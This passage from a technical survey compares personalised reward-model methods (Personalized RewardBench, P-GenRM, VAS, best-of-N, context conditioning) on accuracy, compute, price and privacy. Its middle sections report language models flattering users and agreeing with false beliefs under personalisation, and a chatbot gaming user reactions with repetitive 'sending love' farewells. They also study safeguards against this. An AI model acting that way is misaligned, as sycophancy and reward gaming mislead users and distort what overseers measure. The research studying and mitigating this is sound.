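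Pref-LaMP is also a weak test of taste. Since the rejected title describes a different paper, a reward model can often find the right one by matching it to the abstract, which may explain why a shared reward reached 85%. ROUGE-1 ignores meaning and word order. If the real title is "Faster Search in Large Graphs", then "Quicker Lookup for Big Networks" scores zero and "Large Search in Faster Graphs" scores 100. Retrieval also led by 1.5 points on BERTScore, which compares meaning. Neither measure shows whether the author would have preferred the model's title to their own.

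### A benchmark that tries to separate taste from quality

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 forum questions whose askers had explained what they needed. An earlier dataset, LaMP-QA, already contained a list of personal criteria drawn from each explanation. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them.

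On a five-point scale, human raters gave the chosen answers 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the criteria and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. For factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the averages were 4.9 to 5.0 for chosen answers and 4.3 to 4.7 for rejected ones. The answers in each pair therefore differ mainly in how well they meet the criteria, but the rejected ones are also somewhat worse in general.

Without information about the user, a model has to rely on general ideas of a good answer. The highest accuracy under this condition was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on questions about lifestyle and personal development. When Ma and colleagues gave the same model the personal criteria, it reached 98% to 99%. Adding a user's earlier questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first predict the criteria from those questions restored the lost accuracy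 and often raised it above its original level.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 (best-of-N), and to train the same Qwen model with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks.

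This is an improvement, but with six models a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also depends heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which ranked last on the benchmark but produced the second-best answers with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. None of the six was a personal reward model, so the test doesn't show that more accurate user weights lead to better answers.

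The PPO results also show over-optimisation. Ma and colleagues applied no penalty for moving away from the base model. On questions about society and culture, PPO with a reward model of 67% accuracy lowered the judged score from 0.14 to 0.01, while PPO with one of 56% accuracy raised it to 0.34. Best-of-16 improved on the base model with every reward model, probably because it could choose only from answers the base model had written.

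### Writing out the criteria before scoring

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced P-GenRM, a language model that explains its scores. It reads three of a user's earlier choices and any stated preferences, then describes what the user probably wants from the current request. It then lists weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. For one PRISM participant, it gave helpfulness and factuality the most weight for both a music recommendation and a discussion of moral responsibility, but added openness to philosophical debate as a criterion only for the discussion. A weighted sum of base functions can make such a distinction only if those functions already make it.

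Training begins with examples of such reasoning, which OpenAI's o3 wrote and the researchers filtered. Reinforcement learning then rewards P-GenRM for ranking the pair correctly and, with half as much weight, for criteria that cover the user's stated or inferred preferences. A final stage adds harder pairs. To reduce noise, P-GenRM can write 16 evaluations for the user, score the answers again using the histories of eight similar users, and add the average scores from the two steps.

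| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena users | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with 16 evaluations and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM with 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The last row is close to a control that many other studies lack. P-GenRM scored 5.8 points lower on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 lower on PRISM when it used only similar users' histories than when it made a single evaluation from the user's own history. This is better evidence for a personal signal than the linear tests on PRISM gave. But the benchmark's creators selected its data to suit personalisation, and a user's own history may also help by covering related topics.

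Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Three language models rated how well its answers suited each user on a five-point scale. The average rose from 2.95 to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with reinforcement learning, above the 3.16 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training. P-GenRM can therefore be used to improve answers as well as rank them, at least according to language models' ratings. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the shared reward for comparison, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

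### When users' choices reward agreement

People often choose answers that agree with them, and a personal reward model can learn this as a preference. Suppose one base function measures accuracy, another measures agreement, and a user states a false belief. A correction scores (1, 0) and an answer that endorses the belief scores (0, 1). With shared weights of (2, 0.5), the correction's reward is 1.5 higher, but with this user's personal weights of (1, 1.5), the endorsement's reward is 0.5 higher. If the base model writes the two answers equally often, optimising with β = 2 gives the correction 95% of the time under the shared reward and 27% under the personal one.

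The user may have acquired those weights without wanting agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human choices and found only a modest preference for agreement, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 15.8% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 14.3%. But a model can learn from valid claims that agreement earns reward, and then agree with false claims too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that a larger N in best-of-N sampling selects answers from further into the upper tail of the reward. A small bias towards agreement can therefore have a large effect on the answers users receive.

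Base functions with appealing names can carry the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges that favoured one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, or its opposite. Favouring the value increased inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because such an effect seemed likely, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

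The direct measurements of personalisation come from putting user information in the prompt, not from using user weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users that invited agreement, and measured how often the models agreed when the facts or circumstances didn't justify it. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 points on average, while someone else's profile changed it little. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

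Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. A profile drawn from the student's conversations made models less likely to suggest that the person was at fault. The rate at which models failed to suggest this rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations had much smaller effects on these three models, of 2 to 12 points. The profiles came with a prompt to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

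Personalisation can also make answers less factually accurate. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models that reinforce a user's misconceptions after reading the user's history. Its method uses the model's internal activations to detect when personalisation is distorting facts, then steers the model back towards accurate answers while trying to preserve the personal style.

Personalisation doesn't have to cause these problems. Jain and colleagues found no significant increase for GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed in the larger test. Agreement is also the right response to a valid claim or a genuine preference. A personal reward model can give agreement a negative weight for a user who repeatedly chooses blunt corrections, whereas under a shared reward they would get as much flattery as everyone else.

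### Keeping truthfulness outside the user's control

A developer can add protected scores ψ, with fixed weights μ, to the personal reward:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y) + μ · ψ(x, y)

Users' choices change λ_u but not μ. The protected scores need their own training data, because learned base functions have no fixed meaning and a developer can't simply pick out one that measures truthfulness and freeze it. Even with fixed weights on the protected scores, a large enough weight on agreement can outweigh truthfulness. A safer rule for best-of-N is to discard answers whose truthfulness score is too low and apply the user's weights only to the rest. Errors in the truthfulness score limit how well this rule works.

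The closest tested example is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions alongside separate objectives for helpfulness and safety. The developers set the weights, so users' reactions influenced only one part of the reward. Helpfulness and safety largely held up, but with a high weight on reactions, the model began to end messages with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. A lower weight avoided the repetitive farewells, although "bye" still became more common.

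Developers could also look for unusual personal rewards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that a set of reward functions can match a population's choices overall even if some of them represent extreme views. It proposes a disagreement score, the probability that a reward function and a randomly chosen person prefer different answers. Developers could examine a user's reward more closely if it scores high, but the score can't distinguish a harmful preference from a rare and harmless one. It would also miss a taste for flattery, because a taste that most people share produces little disagreement.

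Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving a user's profile out of the model's input, or summarising it differently, when a request calls for factual correction. The profile could still shape a recipe or a travel plan without influencing the answer to a medical question. But it may contain facts that the medical answer needs, such as an allergy, so a filter would have to remove the user's opinions and keep those facts.

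## Cost and flexibility compared

After deciding which parts of an answer users may influence, a developer still has to choose a method for personalising them. No method is clearly ahead in published tests, so the choice may depend on cost and flexibility.

The table compares three set-ups. Compute is per answer token, in units where a plain 7-billion-parameter model uses 7. The figures assume a 1-billion-parameter value or reward network, 20 candidate tokens per step for VAS, and a 500-token answer.

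| | Factorised reward with VAS | Factorised reward with best-of-N | Context-conditioned preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward network, then J value functions | Reward network | The language model, on many users' contexts |
| Training labels | Many users' choices, overlapping for PReF | The same | Many users' choices, no overlap needed |
| From a new user | 10–20 choices | 10–20 choices | 4–8 choices, or a description |
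| Stored per user | 6–8 numbers | 6–8 numbers | About 3,000 tokens of choices, or a summary of 50–320 tokens |
| Compute per token | 27 | 8N | 49 with a full history, 10 with a summary |
| Access to the base model | Token probabilities at every step | Finished answers | Weights, to train it |
| New objective | Train another value function | Add another score | Describe it, or train again |
| New base model | Usually retrain the value functions | No retraining | Train again, though written summaries can carry over |

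### Training

Both factorised methods need a reward network. PReF's network also needs overlapping labels, and Shenfeld and colleagues describe collecting a large human dataset with such labels as an important goal for future work.

Best-of-N requires no further training, but VAS also needs value functions trained on scored answers from the base model. Han and colleagues kept most of each value network frozen, trained only small added matrices and the output layer, and tried up to three learning rates per task. Six separate value functions could therefore take up to 18 training runs. Sharing one frozen network among the six would save storage but not computation, because each set of added matrices changes the network's internal numbers and so needs its own pass through the text.

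Context-conditioned training needs more data and compute. When Singh and colleagues halved FSPO's Roleplay data per user, the win rate fell from 82.6% to 78.3%. With a quarter of the data, it fell to 69.5%, lower than when training without any user information. If each example includes 3,000 tokens of history, one pass over a million preferences requires processing 3 billion tokens of history.

POPI requires less training if it stops after the summarising model, but how much this lowers the win rate depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training the answering model as well raised the win rate only from 63.8% to 64.0% on explanations, but from 55.4% to 70.1% on Roleplay.

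### What each user adds

The numbers of choices in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that FSPO learns faster than PReF. A user who writes a description doesn't need to make any choices.

Eight weights take up 32 bytes at 32-bit precision. A 3,000-token history takes up about 12,000 bytes, and a 200-token summary about 800. For a million users, the weights would total 32 megabytes, the histories 12 gigabytes and the summaries 0.8 gigabytes, all of which are cheap to store.

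A server can avoid rereading a user's history by caching the internal numbers that the model computed for it, but this cache is much bigger than the text. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters keeps two lists of 4,096 numbers for each token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a 3,000-token history. Many newer models have much smaller caches, but keeping one ready for every user is still expensive.

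### VAS against best-of-N

Han and colleagues compare the compute of the two methods with simple formulas. Let m be the compute that the base model needs per token and n the compute of the value or reward network. Leaving out a factor for the length of the answer, which is the same for both, the costs are

VAS: m + kn, best-of-N: N(m + n)

For each token, VAS runs the base model once and the value network on k candidate tokens. Best-of-N runs both networks on all N answers. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, a 7-billion-parameter base model has m = 7. The table uses k = 20 and N = 128.

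| Value or reward network | VAS | Best-of-128 | Best-of-128 relative to VAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters (n = 1) | 27 | 1,024 | 38 times |
| 7 billion parameters (n = 7) | 147 | 1,792 | 12 times |

Han and colleagues claim only that best-of-128 takes at least six times as much compute as VAS. The likely reason is that n stands for two different networks. Their main value networks had 7 billion parameters, but their reward models for summaries had only 0.78 billion. Best-of-128 then takes 128 × 7.78 = 996 units of compute, which is 6.8 times the 147 for VAS. Even if the reward model took no compute, best-of-128 would take 896 units, or 6.1 times as much as VAS.

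With a 7-billion-parameter value network, VAS still needs 21 times as much compute per token as the plain model. A 1-billion-parameter network reduces this to 3.9 times. The relative increase is smaller for a large base model. With m = 70 and n = 1, VAS needs 90 units of compute, 29% more than the base model alone.

Compute also depends on the number of value networks. One shared network with six outputs takes 27 units of compute, the same as a network with one output, because a single pass gives all six values. Six separate networks take 7 + 6 × 20 × 1 = 127. Best-of-16 with PReF's half-billion-parameter reward network, which also gives all J scores in one pass, takes slightly less, at 120. A shared value network is therefore much better than separate ones if it predicts the six values as accurately. Han and colleagues trained theirs separately, so their results don't show whether it does.

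These formulas count operations rather than measure time. A server can evaluate the 20 candidate tokens together, which takes less than 20 times as long as evaluating one, but the base model can't continue until this is done. Best-of-N can generate all its answers in parallel, but the user sees nothing until they are finished and scored. With VAS, the user can read the answer as the model writes it.

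Few papers report measured times. In the PAD experiments, choosing the best of ten answers took about five times as long as steering. Wang and colleagues timed only the scoring of answers. Their method, P-TTT, which writes a user's choices into the reward model's weights, took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds for a batch of 32 examples. This was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as keeping the choices in the prompt, and 6.2 to 9.7 times as fast as fine-tuning a model for each user. Much of the speedup over prompting comes from not processing the user's history with every answer. A factorised reward has the same advantage, because the network that computes φ doesn't process the history either.

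### What a history in the prompt costs

If the model reads 3,000 tokens of history before writing a 500-token answer, it processes 3,500 tokens instead of 500. With m = 7, this raises the compute per answer token from 7 to 49, which is more than VAS needs with a small value network. Replacing the history with a 200-token summary lowers the figure to 9.8. If the server has cached the history, the model only has to attend to it while writing, which adds about a tenth to the plain model's compute for a model of Llama 2's shape.

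Prices for commercial models show the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Writing input to the cache costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.10. A 500-token answer would cost 0.5 cents if the model did no extra reasoning. The table shows how much the information about the user adds to that cost.

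| Information about the user | First request | Each later request | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000-token history, no caching | 0.60 cents | 0.60 cents | 12.0 cents |
| 3,000-token history, cached | 0.75 cents | 0.03 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 200-token summary, no caching | 0.04 cents | 0.04 cents | 0.8 cents |

Without caching, the history costs more than the answer. Caching saves money from the second request if the cache hasn't expired. OpenAI also offers a 12-hour cache, but writing to it costs 2.5 times the input price, so it saves money only from the third request. Neither cache saves money for someone who asks one question a day.

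A summary is cheap even without a cache. Having GPT-6.1 Sol write it from the history would add about 0.8 cents, once. POPI's summaries averaged 53 tokens for explanations and 321 for reviews, compared with about 530 from the same model before training. They became shorter because Chen and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the original summarising model, though they didn't penalise length directly.

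Summaries written separately for each prompt would lose this advantage, because the model would have to reread the history every time. They also helped little, raising POPI's average win rate on explanations by only 1.3 points across eight answering models.

LoRe and PAL can shorten the context further. Chen and colleagues adapted both to place one learned token before the prompt. The LoRe version won 65.3% of comparisons with the unmodified model on Roleplay, close to POPI's 70.1%, but only 51.0% on explanations, where POPI won 64.0%.

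By comparison, best-of-16 with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about 8 cents for the output tokens alone. A developer paying by the token would need good evidence that choosing among 16 answers helps more than a summary in the prompt.

### Which interfaces still return token probabilities

To use VAS on a model that runs on someone else's servers, as Han and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, a developer needs probabilities for several candidate tokens at each step. Commercial interfaces usually call these "logprobs", short for log probabilities.

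Newer models often don't provide log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't support them or a custom temperature. One user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction on reasoning models back to o1-preview, released in 2024.

Some models have returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but VAS needs probabilities for alternative tokens, not just the chosen one. Users tested several models in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's probability, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. A later test of GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

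OpenAI's model guide lists a no-reasoning setting for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. Terra is therefore more likely to return probabilities, but a developer would have to test this.

Google added the feature to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Later models seem to have lost it. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that it worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer describes requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that worked until one day the server rejected them. These are users' reports, and Google may have changed the interface since, but they show that a product built on VAS could stop working without warning.

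Even when probabilities are available, steering through a commercial interface is expensive because the developer has to send a new request for each token, with the prompt and all the text so far. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the requests add up to about 375,000 input tokens. At $2 per million, they cost 75 cents, compared with 0.6 cents for an ordinary request. Caching would reduce this cost, but VAS is much more practical when the developer runs the base model and can read its probabilities directly.

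### How leading assistants personalise

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini personalise responses mainly by adding text to the model's input, which requires neither token probabilities nor separate model weights for each user. By the end of 2025, all three accepted standing instructions and could draw on earlier conversations. ChatGPT and Claude also offered ready-made styles.

Giving a general-purpose model a memory is simpler than context-conditioned preference optimisation because it doesn't require training on pairs of answers that record which user chose which. FSPO's training might help such a model use labelled choices, but the benefit could be smaller than in the FSPO experiments because today's models follow written instructions much better than the 3-billion-parameter model used there. Outside developers can also add a factorised reward to an assistant by using it to rank several of the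 assistant's answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with revisions by GPT-4o.

### Adding an objective

Best-of-N can use a new scoring function, such as one that measures reading level, as soon as a developer writes it, because the function only has to score finished answers. VAS also needs a value function trained to predict reading level from unfinished text. Han and colleagues had to train one even for answer length, which a computer can count directly once the answer is complete. With separate value networks, a developer can add the new function without changing the others, whereas a shared network needs a new output and more training.

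Either way, each user also needs a weight for the new score. If the developer has kept a user's earlier choices between answers, they can score those answers again and refit all the weights. Otherwise, they have to ask new questions or let users set the new weight themselves.

With context-conditioned methods, a user can write "use short words". If the model doesn't follow the instruction reliably, the developer needs new training pairs and another round of preference training.

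### When a user's taste changes

Logistic regression counts old and new choices equally. If a user picks the more formal answer in nine of ten choices, then changes their mind and picks the less formal one in nine of the next ten, the formality weight fitted to all 20 choices is zero. The developer can drop old choices or count them less, but this also requires keeping the choices with their dates. A slider that sets the weight directly avoids the problem.

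Changing the labels in a prompt may not be enough, since the reward models that Wang and colleagues tested seldom responded to reversed labels. A sentence such as "I now prefer casual answers" is probably more effective because it states the preference directly. The developer also has to remove any old summary that contradicts it.

### Moving to a new base model

A factorised reward scores text, so the base functions and user weights can stay the same when the base model changes. Best-of-N then needs no retraining. Value functions are less portable because they predict how a particular model will continue a text. Liu and colleagues reused one within a model family, but a model that writes very differently would need new value functions.

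After context-conditioned training, the ability to use a history lies in the old model's weights, so a new model must be trained again. Learned tokens like those for LoRe and PAL also work only with the model that learned them. Written summaries transfer better to other models, though not always. With the eight other models that Chen and colleagues tested, POPI's summaries had an average win rate of 79.9% on reviews, compared with 62.9% for the original choices. On Roleplay, their average win rate was only 52.6%, and the summaries made three of the eight models' answers worse than no personalisation. Claude 4 Sonnet's answers with the summaries won only 37.6% of comparisons with its default answers.

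### Inspecting and protecting what is stored

Users can read and correct a written summary, though the model may not act on everything in it. They can understand little from a list of learned weights, since learned base functions have no fixed meaning. A developer who wants adjustable weights can instead use named objectives, such as length and formality, and give each one a slider. Sliders are easy to understand, but they leave out the qualities that PReF might have discovered in people's choices.

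Storing eight weights also exposes less about a person than storing a history, which may mention an illness, an employer or a child's name. But anyone with the base functions can use the weights to predict which of two answers the person would prefer, including answers about politics or religion. A developer who keeps the original choices to refit the weights later still has to protect a history.

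Best-of-N allows unusual privacy because the user's weights can stay on their device. The server can send 16 answers, each with six scores, and the device needs only 96 multiplications to rank them. With VAS, the server normally needs the weights to choose each token. Context-conditioned methods send the user's information to the model with every uncached request, and caching makes the provider keep it for longer. In May 2026, OpenAI made 24 hours the default cache retention period for organisations that hadn't opted out of data retention.

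### When each method is the better choice

Putting user information in the context suits facts and explicit instructions, and closed models that already follow such instructions well. It is cheapest when the information fits in a short summary, or when a user sends enough requests in one session to make caching worthwhile. Training the whole model on preferences makes sense only if the developer can train it, has preference data from many users and finds that prompting alone doesn't work.

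Best-of-N suits developers who have a factorised reward but only a closed model, who change base models often, or who are still trying out objectives. It uses less compute than VAS when sampling three or fewer answers is enough, assuming a 1-billion-parameter value network. It is a poor choice for long answers and heavy traffic, and for users whose preferred style the base model rarely produces.

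VAS is the better choice for a developer who runs a large base model, can steer it with a small shared value network and expects to keep it for some time. Training would take roughly 550 million of the units used above if the developer sampled 100,000 answers of 500 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a 1-billion-parameter reward network and trained a value network of the same size on them once. VAS then saves about 50,000 units per answer compared with best-of-16, so the savings would match the compute used for training after roughly 11,000 answers. Several training runs or six separate value networks would raise that figure, but a busy service could still reach it within a day.
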